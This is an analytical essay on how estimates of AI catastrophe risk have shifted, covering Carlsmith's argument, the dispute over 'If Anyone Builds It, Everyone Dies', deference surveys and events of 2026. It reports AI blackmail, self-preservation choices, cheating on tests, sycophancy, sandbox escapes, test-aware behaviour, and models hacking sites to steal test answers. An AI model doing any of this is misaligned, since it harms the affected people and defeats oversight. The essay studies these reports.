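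Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument for AI risk showed a similar pattern. They gave a catastrophe of the kind he described a 1% chance by 2070, compared with his original 5%. If AIs did start seeking power and causing enormous damage, he thought there was a 40% chance that humanity would lose control for good, while they put it at 5%. But in separate questions, they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, and a 6% chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe by 2200 if it did. Together, those answers imply a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows by 2200. The longer period might explain why this is higher than 1%, or the superforecasters may have given lower numbers when they had to break the argument into steps. Carlsmith moved a little toward their estimates.

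Some of the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI's gold-medal-level result in July 2025 should multiply anyone's odds that the experts are the better guides to AI progress by almost four. It is much weaker evidence on the main dispute, because someone can expect rapid progress in mathematics and still doubt that AI could kill everybody.

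### People who gave their reasons

Individual records avoid some of the problems with surveys, since the same person answers each time and often explains the change. Carlsmith's is the clearest. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps were true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power: 65%.
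2. They will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI safely than to build a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of it will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This will end with AI permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

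0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to more than 10%. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that he had realised soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. Together with his 65% chance of such AI, it implied that he was about 92% confident that things would be fine even if somebody built it. But when he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

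So he was correcting an inconsistency, not reacting to a new model. An earlier arrival date couldn't have produced the new number by itself, because even if he had become certain that such AI would exist by 2070, the product of his other five probabilities would have been only about 8%.

Carlsmith used his mistake to argue that people should be able to anticipate some of their own updates. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but his gut reaction when he tried the new ones was as if he hadn't. Probability theory limits how much more worried people can expect to become. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%, because a higher chance would mean that their estimate should already be above 5%.

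A single estimate can also depend on fairly arbitrary adjustments. One forum writer combined probabilities for 11 claims and got a p(doom) of about 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high, adjusted it for various biases, and got 3.38%. A year later their estimate was 17.42%, partly because the writer's views on some of the claims had changed.

For some people, political events mattered more than anything a model did. Carl Feynman, an AI engineer who has known Yudkowsky since the 1990s, commented on an interview by the podcaster Liron that he had lowered his p(doom) when prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence. AI behaving well in tests didn't reassure him, because he had predicted in about 2002 that an AI would learn to recognise tests and be nice during them.

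The most widely read estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, warning publicly that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quoted the reply, in which he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried that AI would improve itself until it became superintelligent, and Anthropic had found that this self-improvement was "happening faster than we thought". He also said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

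Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that other well-known figures had been giving numbers similar to Hubinger's for years, although many readers took his statement as a shocking new admission. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had said 10% to 20%. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. Hubinger's statement shows what worried him in 2026, but he didn't give an earlier figure of his own, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried overall. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted a comment by his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more concerned. This was Marks' impression, and he didn't offer any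 data.

### How an estimate can stay level

Hubinger's reply contains one reason for a lower estimate and another for a higher one. Present models are fairly safe, but the dangerous kind may arrive sooner. Reasons like these can cancel out. Leaving aside catastrophes that don't involve general AI:

p(doom by 2100) = P(general AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Suppose that in 2020 someone thought general AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. Their p(doom) was 25%. By 2026 they are 90% sure that it will arrive by then, but they have seen language models follow instructions and answer moral questions sensibly, so they lower the chance that it would cause a catastrophe to 28%. Their p(doom) is still about 25%, although they have changed their mind about both timelines and alignment.

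Earlier dates can also raise the second number, because they leave less time to make AI safe. For someone who was always sure that AGI would arrive this century, this is the only way earlier dates can raise the total. At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the relationship was weak.

Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum described this kind of trade-off when they explained how their views had changed in 2023. One had lowered their estimate of the risk from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, which they hadn't expected. They had also become less worried about misaligned AI over the next five years and more worried about people misusing AI. Another said the change in public debate had lowered their p(doom), but only moderately, because timelines now looked shorter. They had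 also become more optimistic about training AI to behave well in ordinary situations. A later commenter was more pessimistic, citing a former DeepMind employee who had found that larger models were better at exploiting flaws in the system that scored their answers.

Katja Grace suggested an example to Carlsmith that shows which way estimates should tend to move. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign after the first mile. You also think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If you see no sign after the first mile, your risk rises to 10%, even though you have learned nothing about the size of the waterfall. Someone who thought in 2020 that general AI was likely this century, but not certain, is in much the same position. Progress since then should have raised their p(doom)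 a little even if they learned nothing about alignment. If it stayed level, something else must have made them more hopeful, such as how language models behave or how governments reacted. These surveys can't show how often that happened, because none of them recorded both probabilities for the same people at two different dates.

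## Can evidence from language models count against the case for near-certain catastrophe?

Most of the people in those surveys were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book claims that everyone on Earth will die, not just that everyone might, if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the arguments for and against the book).

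That autumn, Collier's review and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) both complained that nothing learned from language models seemed to count against this thesis. If the complaint is accurate, either language models are irrelevant to superintelligence, or Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their view from evidence.

### The charge

Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when the facts help them and rely on pure reasoning when they don't. Chapter five, for example, answers five objections to the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, such as that it might trade with people or keep them as pets. People had already made all five in 2008. She also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have to discuss present AI, because its continuing improvement is the best reason to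 expect superintelligence, even though they don't believe that studying it can teach anyone much about superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by mentioning that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Barnett had already argued in 2023 that MIRI should admit that human values had become easier to specify. He and his co-founders now complain more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with what had happened.

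Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anyone look suspicious. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

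The comparison leaves out that people trust coworkers because they have known many other people, hardly any of whom turned out to be poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences. Experience with weaker AI is a partial substitute, and the two sides disagree about how good it is.

### Human motives or alien ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI strange goals, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. In the book's online appendix they list six cases that they think fit:

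- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered people excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

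Barnett and colleagues think all six look human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. Collier makes the same point about "Sydney", the Bing persona that wrote jealous, angry messages after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. She adds that flattery has an ordinary commercial explanation, since it keeps customers using the product.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by the forum writer S.K., gives stranger examples. GPT-4o developed a fixation on spirals, and two Claude models tended to drift into what people called spiritual bliss. During its antisemitic episode, Grok impersonated Hitler, apparently after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Hardly any human employee would respond to that instruction in this way.

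Nobody had written down in advance what an alien motive would look like in a chatbot, so both sides can claim most of these cases as evidence. AIs could be dangerous whether their motives are alien or human. One reader of Barnett and colleagues pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. S.K. thinks that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

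These replies support the claim that AI is dangerous, but they weaken the claim that it is almost certain to kill everyone. Most people care at least a little whether strangers live. If AI picks up human motives from human writing, we can be less sure that it won't pick up this concern for strangers.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can act only on genes, which don't store what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every number in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that upbringing doesn't work this way for extramarital sex, because people who condemn it still have it. Barnett and colleagues are right that developers have much finer control than evolution did, but finer control over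 behaviour can't rule out an AI that behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Collier originally wrote that an intelligence explosion, or FOOM, was "load-bearing" for everything else in the book. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In the book's story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world, the authors deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until it had already won. Harms also went through the book's main claims, such as that AI minds are alien and that power is useful for nearly any goal, and found that most don't depend on how fast AI improves.

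Collier replied in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme of several possible wordings and that it was inaccurate. But she still objected, more narrowly, that the story needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it, because Sable first finds a workable escape plan when its engineers leave it to think overnight for sixteen hours. Other readers answered that Sable's predecessors had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that real models had made similar jumps, for instance when OpenAI trained them to reason at length. Collier asked why, if Sable is only a stronger version of models that people have already studied, nothing they learned from those models would help to contain it.

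Collier expected the authors to say that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on any particular design, and Harms fully agreed. He thought the book discussed language models because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand about what they build. This view of the dangers explains why the conclusion could survive a complete change of technology. But it also means that the opacity of neural networks can't be essential to the argument, although it may increase the danger. Collier's complaint about selective evidence therefore still has some force.

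The remaining dispute is about what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "one try". They argue that AI will go from being too weak to kill everyone to being able to succeed if it tried, and that whatever keeps it safe after that point has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Nobody can easily switch off Microsoft, but Microsoft can't conquer the world either, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find faults and fix them. They think OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by finding and fixing faults like this. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have launched many spacecraft before but get only one attempt because a miss kills everybody.

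Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the critical attempt. If AI ever becomes able to take over, there will be a first time when it could, even if that moment is hard to identify. Collier thinks it would be, because success would depend on how people and other AIs responded, and because some steps, such as engineering new organisms, might need slow experiments however clever the AI was. How easily the moment can be identified matters much less than whether methods that work on weaker AI keep working on stronger AI. Language models provide evidence about that, because each new generation is a test of the methods developed for the last one.

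By the end of the exchange, Collier and Harms were closer in their views than their essays suggest. She said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die. He agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that this was certain, and said that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

### Whether one theory can be unfalsifiable by itself

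Barnett had already called MIRI's view unfalsifiable in 2024, after MIRI announced its campaign to halt AI development. He put the risk of extinction below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused. He argued that a theory good enough to justify so much confidence should produce surprising predictions about the years before the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's usual answer is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said that scientists have strong evidence about where these processes end and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. Another participant noted that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can usually also say where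 the asteroid will be next month.

Kokotajlo thought Barnett was misusing the idea of falsifiability, which he argued is a relation between two theories. If the pessimists and the optimists predict the same events until it is too late, nobody can test either theory before then, so he thought it unfair to call only the pessimists' view unfalsifiable. A commenter disagreed, using the claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". His return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but no amount of waiting would refute the first. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return is still very slight evidence against the first.

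In terms of probability, Kokotajlo is right, because evidence can favour one of two rival theories only by counting against the other. This is a problem for Barnett and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that the theory of near-certain catastrophe is untestable, but also that it would "most naturally predict" people catching AIs in murderous plots. If it does predict that, it has been tested and has done badly, but if it doesn't, friendly chatbots aren't evidence for the optimists' view either.

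But the commenter also had a point, since a theory compatible with nearly any outcome deserves little credit for the one that occurs. In the discussion of an earlier essay that made the same charge, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom admitted that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

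Another participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that people at MIRI had grown more confident in their view over the years. The participant argued that they must have seen evidence that was more likely if they were right, and that seeing the opposite should have made them less confident. As an example of such evidence, one pessimist said that other researchers' alignment plans had kept turning out to have visible flaws, and that those researchers mostly didn't seem to learn from them. This counts as evidence because the plans could have held up or the researchers could have learned, but it depends heavily on the pessimist's own judgement of other people's work.

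### How far good behaviour should move someone

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose someone is 90% sure that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, and then companies release assistants that mostly behave well. If the catastrophe view is false, good behaviour had a probability of 0.95. If the view is true, suppose good behaviour was still fairly likely, at 0.8. The person's new confidence should be:

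(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.88

So confidence in the catastrophe view falls by only about two percentage points. If good behaviour had a probability of just 0.3 under that view, confidence would fall to about 74%.

| Probability of good behaviour if the catastrophe view is true | Confidence after good behaviour | Confidence after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 97% |
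| 0.3 | 74% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 99% |

With the 0.8 figure, badly behaved assistants would have raised the person's confidence to about 97%, so good behaviour has to lower it somewhat. The person's confidence can stay the same only if they hold that assistants were equally likely to behave well whether or not the person is right, in which case bad behaviour shouldn't have raised it.

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", Carlsmith describes overhearing someone break this rule in 2018. The person, who was worried, said they would accept evidence from experiments as a reason for concern, but only abstract arguments as a reason for comfort. The remark was offhand, but Carlsmith responded that this is "not how it works".

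The limits he described for people who think the risk is tiny also apply to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure should give less than a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%, and someone who is 90% sure should give at most a 20% chance to ever dropping to 50%. Confident people should also expect to become slightly more confident most of the time. If you are 99% sure who won an election, you should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will confirm it. So a pessimist's slowly growing certainty isn't suspicious, as long as some possible observation would cause a rare, large drop in that certainty.

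The main disagreement is over how strongly the pessimists' theory predicted that weak AI would behave badly, which determines its row in the table. S.K. thinks it hardly did, because no current model could survive on its own or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. Bostrom also expected a weak AI to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Barnett and colleagues think the theory predicted visible plotting, which would put it near the bottom of the table. The older writings support S.K. better, so the good behaviour of chatbots should have lowered a confident pessimist's estimated probability of catastrophe by a few percentage points, and probably not by 40.

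But this defence creates two problems. If the behaviour of weak AI reveals almost nothing, the same is true of the six cases in the book's appendix. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count MechaHitler in their favour and ignore the hundreds of millions of people whose chatbot has never said anything of the kind. And if pessimists agree with Harms that the argument works without a sudden jump, they should expect the clumsy early deception that Adamczewski described, which moves them to a lower row of the table. They can fairly reply that some of it has appeared, as when Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail.

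Harmless releases of language models are evidence against near-certain catastrophe, but that evidence accumulates slowly. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander discusses a similar case, in which people warned that sending new weapons to Ukraine might lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. He compares a theory that each new weapon has a 2% chance of causing this with a theory that it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear attack should still give the first theory 48.5%. After 20 deliveries, the same calculation gives about 40%. This calculation assumes that each delivery is a separate test. Twenty chatbots trained in much the same way are closer to one test repeated, particularly if all of them are too weak to do anything drastic.

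Evidence about ability can also raise the estimated risk. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 42% overall. OpenAI has since released a real GPT-6. If it seems scarily smart to this person, their estimate should now be 50%, even if it answers questions politely. Barnett was appropriately cautious about GPT-4 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he wrote that its good behaviour was significant evidence, but not proof, that smarter AI would be easy to align.

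### What would change people's minds

It is easier to judge whether people respond to evidence if they say beforehand what would change their views. Carlsmith suggested several things that might reassure a sceptic over time, and others have named or implied their own tests.

| Observation | Which way it should move people | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Less worried (Carlsmith) | Has not happened |
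| Researchers get much better at understanding what happens inside models | Less worried (Carlsmith) | Some progress |
| People can supervise AI whose behaviour they don't understand | Less worried (Carlsmith) | Has not happened |
| Models show no deception or cheating | Less worried (Carlsmith) | Models have done both |
| Progress is slow, gradual and well coordinated | Less worried (Carlsmith) | Gradual, but fast and competitive |
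| An AI wins gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025 | Towards a sudden takeoff (Christiano) | Happened |
| AI can plan over long periods in messy real-world work | More worried (an online sceptic) | Partly happened |
| People catch ordinary AIs plotting to kill everyone | More worried (implied by Barnett and colleagues) | No known case in ordinary use |

Most of the reassuring events on Carlsmith's list haven't happened, so a sceptic who was counting on them should be more worried now. The sceptic who asked to see long-term planning has also seen a good deal of it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. This sceptic had been warned that there might not be much time left to act once such evidence arrived.

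Christiano's entry is the best example of a commitment, because he had said in advance roughly how much a gold medal would change his view. The two sides in the argument over the book were much less definite. Barnett and colleagues demand testable predictions but don't name an observation that would make them think catastrophe was likely. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to AI built with something like current techniques and understanding, so it wouldn't apply to AI built with a much deeper understanding. But that limit doesn't specify what evidence from present models should make them less sure.

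One pessimist in the 2024 discussion did predict that researchers would still have no clear theory of alignment, and so far they have none. But many optimists didn't expect one either. They expected people to manage without a theory, so the correct prediction is very weak evidence for pessimism.

A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* made a more informative forecast, expecting the worst cheating by models to become mostly less common until AI surpassed people. Recent results on a related kind of misbehaviour are consistent with this forecast. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) described tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

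But the newer model may have known that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test 96% of the time. A well-meaning model would pass such a test, and so would a scheming model that recognised it. This moves the evidence towards the top row of the table of invented numbers, where behaviour changes nobody's mind. Optimists lose their most convenient source of reassurance, but the finding doesn't give pessimists any new evidence that the models are scheming.

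### Being right about AI so far

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Dylan Matthews, April 2026) offers a different reason to take the pessimists seriously. Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and then complained in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting people from helping the poor. Matthews, who now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, says that he was plainly wrong and that he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more".

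Some of Matthews's evidence is too general to score. He praises people he met in 2015 for being open to the idea that AI could improve quickly and matter enormously, and for building careers on it. They deserve credit for this unusual view, but their career choices weren't forecasts, and Matthews naturally remembers the people whose bets paid off. He does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong.

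His better evidence is specific forecasts made in advance. At the end of 2024, Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made forecasts for 2025 that Matthews considers very accurate, apart from those about revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely discussed report on AI progress in 2024, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion, or 25% to 35% more. By contrast, a writer at The Argument who reviewed other people's predictions for 2025 found that those based on a general feeling about AI had done very badly.

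These successful forecasts were about how capable AI would become and how much companies would spend on it. They support the claim that general AI is coming, but are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts help answer only the last question.

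The successful forecasts also came from different people. Yudkowsky was more right than Christiano about the Olympiad, but he was wrong about neural networks and about how much computation AI would need, and Cotra's accuracy about 2025 can't make up for those errors. Kokotajlo, who thinks his own forecasting record is more concrete than Yudkowsky's, said in the 2024 discussion that his views resembled MIRI's but were less extreme. He put the chance of literal extinction below 50% and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. Someone who trusts this group because of its scored forecasts has good reason to be far more worried than Matthews was in 2015, but those forecasts give them no reason to be nearly certain of catastrophe.

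## Did people follow the evidence or prominent voices?

Trusting people because their past forecasts came true is a form of deference, and it can be sensible because few people have time to work out for themselves when general AI will arrive. But if nearly everyone defers to the same handful of forecasters, one forecaster's mistake spreads through the community, and the resulting agreement looks like independent confirmation.

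If people follow the evidence, their views should change soon after events such as a model release, and on some topics but not others. A model that writes good code, for example, is evidence about timelines but not much about alignment. The views of people who don't read each other should also change in similar ways. If people defer to prominent voices, their views should change after an influential post or interview. Many of their beliefs should change together, since someone who trusts Yudkowsky about timelines will probably trust him about the risk of extinction too.

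When people defer to an expert who follows the evidence, their beliefs match both the expert's views and the evidence. A forum commenter described a case from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would very soon reach a certain ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those people and traced the belief back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody in that chain could explain the reasoning, but Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

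### Who people said they trusted

The commenter was replying to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post that invited readers to take a survey. The post's writer suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent, when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), they named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Giving more weight to higher choices made little difference to the results.

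Three of those five other people, Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, had such similar assumptions that the organisers also counted them as one cluster. Yudkowsky was less prominent than critics of the community might expect. But MIRI had long declined to forecast a date, so people may have had less reason to follow him on timelines than on any other subject.

The survey probably understates deference. Anyone could answer it, and people who had thought hard about timelines may have been more eager to. The community also rather admires people who have their own views, and a reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. People also differ on what counts as deferring. Someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model could call the result either their own view or hers. And some of the less popular people on the list may have been deferring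 to Cotra themselves.

People can also defer without noticing. If someone you admire says that AI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, you may think the reasons convinced you when it was mostly the speaker's reputation. You also hear only the reasons the speaker chose to give. The survey's organiser answered that accepting an argument because you find it convincing isn't deference. That's true, but it can be hard to tell whether the argument is what convinced you. Another commenter warned that people can also react against a speaker they dislike. If the AI researcher Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't produce general AI, people who dislike him may become more confident that it can.

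The organisers asked each person once, and only about timelines, so the answers show whom people trusted on timelines in the autumn of 2022, but not whether that trust had changed anyone's mind.

### Why shared sources matter

Suppose you think AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040. Three friends who also started at even odds now put the odds at two to one that it will arrive before then. If each friend looked at different evidence, multiplying their odds gives eight to one, or about 89%. If all three got their odds from the same report, you have only one piece of evidence, which supports odds of only two to one, or about 67%.

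Statisticians have a formula for cases in between, where people's sources partly overlap:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, every opinion counts in full. If r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake and the whole group is worth one person. Nobody has measured r for the people in the survey, but suppose it was 0.3:

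91 ÷ (1 + 90 × 0.3) = 91 ÷ 28 = 3.25

The average of these 91 opinions would be about as reliable as the average of three independent ones. Asking more people would hardly help, because even a thousand opinions would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.1, the 91 opinions would be equivalent to about nine independent ones.

The formula concerns errors that people share. People can also agree because they are right, as astronomers do about the date of the next eclipse, so you can't work out r just by observing that people in AI safety say similar things.

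### Timelines in 2022

GPT-3 had already changed Gwern's mind about scaling in 2020. DeepMind published its Chinchilla result in the spring of 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 that August, and the deference survey followed in October. ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Someone who arrived at a median of 2040 that autumn could have been responding to the models or copying Cotra.

Part of Cotra's ten-year change came from setting a lower bar for what counted as transformative AI. Someone who kept the old definition and looked only at the models had no reason to move by exactly ten years, so shifts of that size would suggest that people copied her number rather than followed the evidence. Checking this would require the same people's forecasts from before and after August, which the survey didn't collect.

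Individual accounts suggest that people often did both. One commenter said they had mostly deferred to Yudkowsky about unfriendly AI in 2014 and 2015 because they thought he was so much smarter. By late 2022, Matthew Barnett had persuaded the commenter to expect AGI later. They then shifted to earlier dates, partly because they had noticed some possible quick improvements to AI and partly because several people had told them AGI was coming soon.

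A researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also gave both kinds of reason in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* (2023). In 2022 the researcher cut back on technical work to do outreach, expecting a surge of public interest in AI. One reason was the expectation that models would soon score so well on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine. Another was a rich person's party where well-connected guests were growing much more anxious about AI. The researcher predicted the surge before ChatGPT came out, and the prediction was correct.

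### "Death with Dignity"

In early April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should work to improve its tiny chance of survival so that it would at least die with more dignity. His argument didn't depend on any new AI model. If people's estimates of the risk jumped that month, his influence would be the most likely explanation.

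The post clearly affected readers' mood. They discussed how to live with the expectation of doom, and some complained that the post would demoralise people who might otherwise have helped. It is much less clear that the post changed their estimates of the risk. One reader said it had revived old fears without revealing any new danger. A podcast with Yudkowsky had already made this reader seriously worried in 2018, four years before the post.

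Others publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky. After he followed up in June with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Christiano published his own list of agreements and disagreements within two weeks. No survey asked the same people for their p(doom) in March and again in May, so nobody knows how many changed their estimates.

### Autumn 2026

The dates for 2026 are much better documented:

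- In June, Anthropic asked for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported.
- In July, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, detected an attack on its systems. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the site to steal the answers to their test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development.
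- At the start of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than earlier models. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, also covered the news that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board for one another.
- On 9 September, news spread that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, noted that people inside and outside the industry had raised such concerns before.
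- On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*.
- In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are for computers, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

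Evidence had been arriving all summer before the alarm in September. OpenAI had published ten mathematical results from Astra before releasing it, and the escapes were more relevant to the fear of losing control than any theorem. The last three items leave this out, so on their own they make it look as though people became alarmed before there was evidence. October's mathematics came too late to have caused September's alarm, but we can't tell from timing alone which of the possible earlier causes was responsible.

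Coxon's resignation probably influenced the public a great deal. The Hugging Face attack had been known for almost two months, but *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the surge in attention to the days after Coxon's post. Coxon's argument wasn't new, either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with earlier resignations. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar one on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days.

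Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view early in 2026, after Leike's resignation and at about the time of Sharma's. Luck may have mattered too. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the claim that AI will kill everyone.

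Employees at the AI companies were worried before Coxon's post spread. Axios had been talking to dozens of them for months and found them increasingly "spooked". Evan Hubinger, whose reply helped spread the post, had been giving similar warnings to a smaller audience for years. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes a 2022 talk in which he guessed that if an AI thought it could kill us, "it just murders us".

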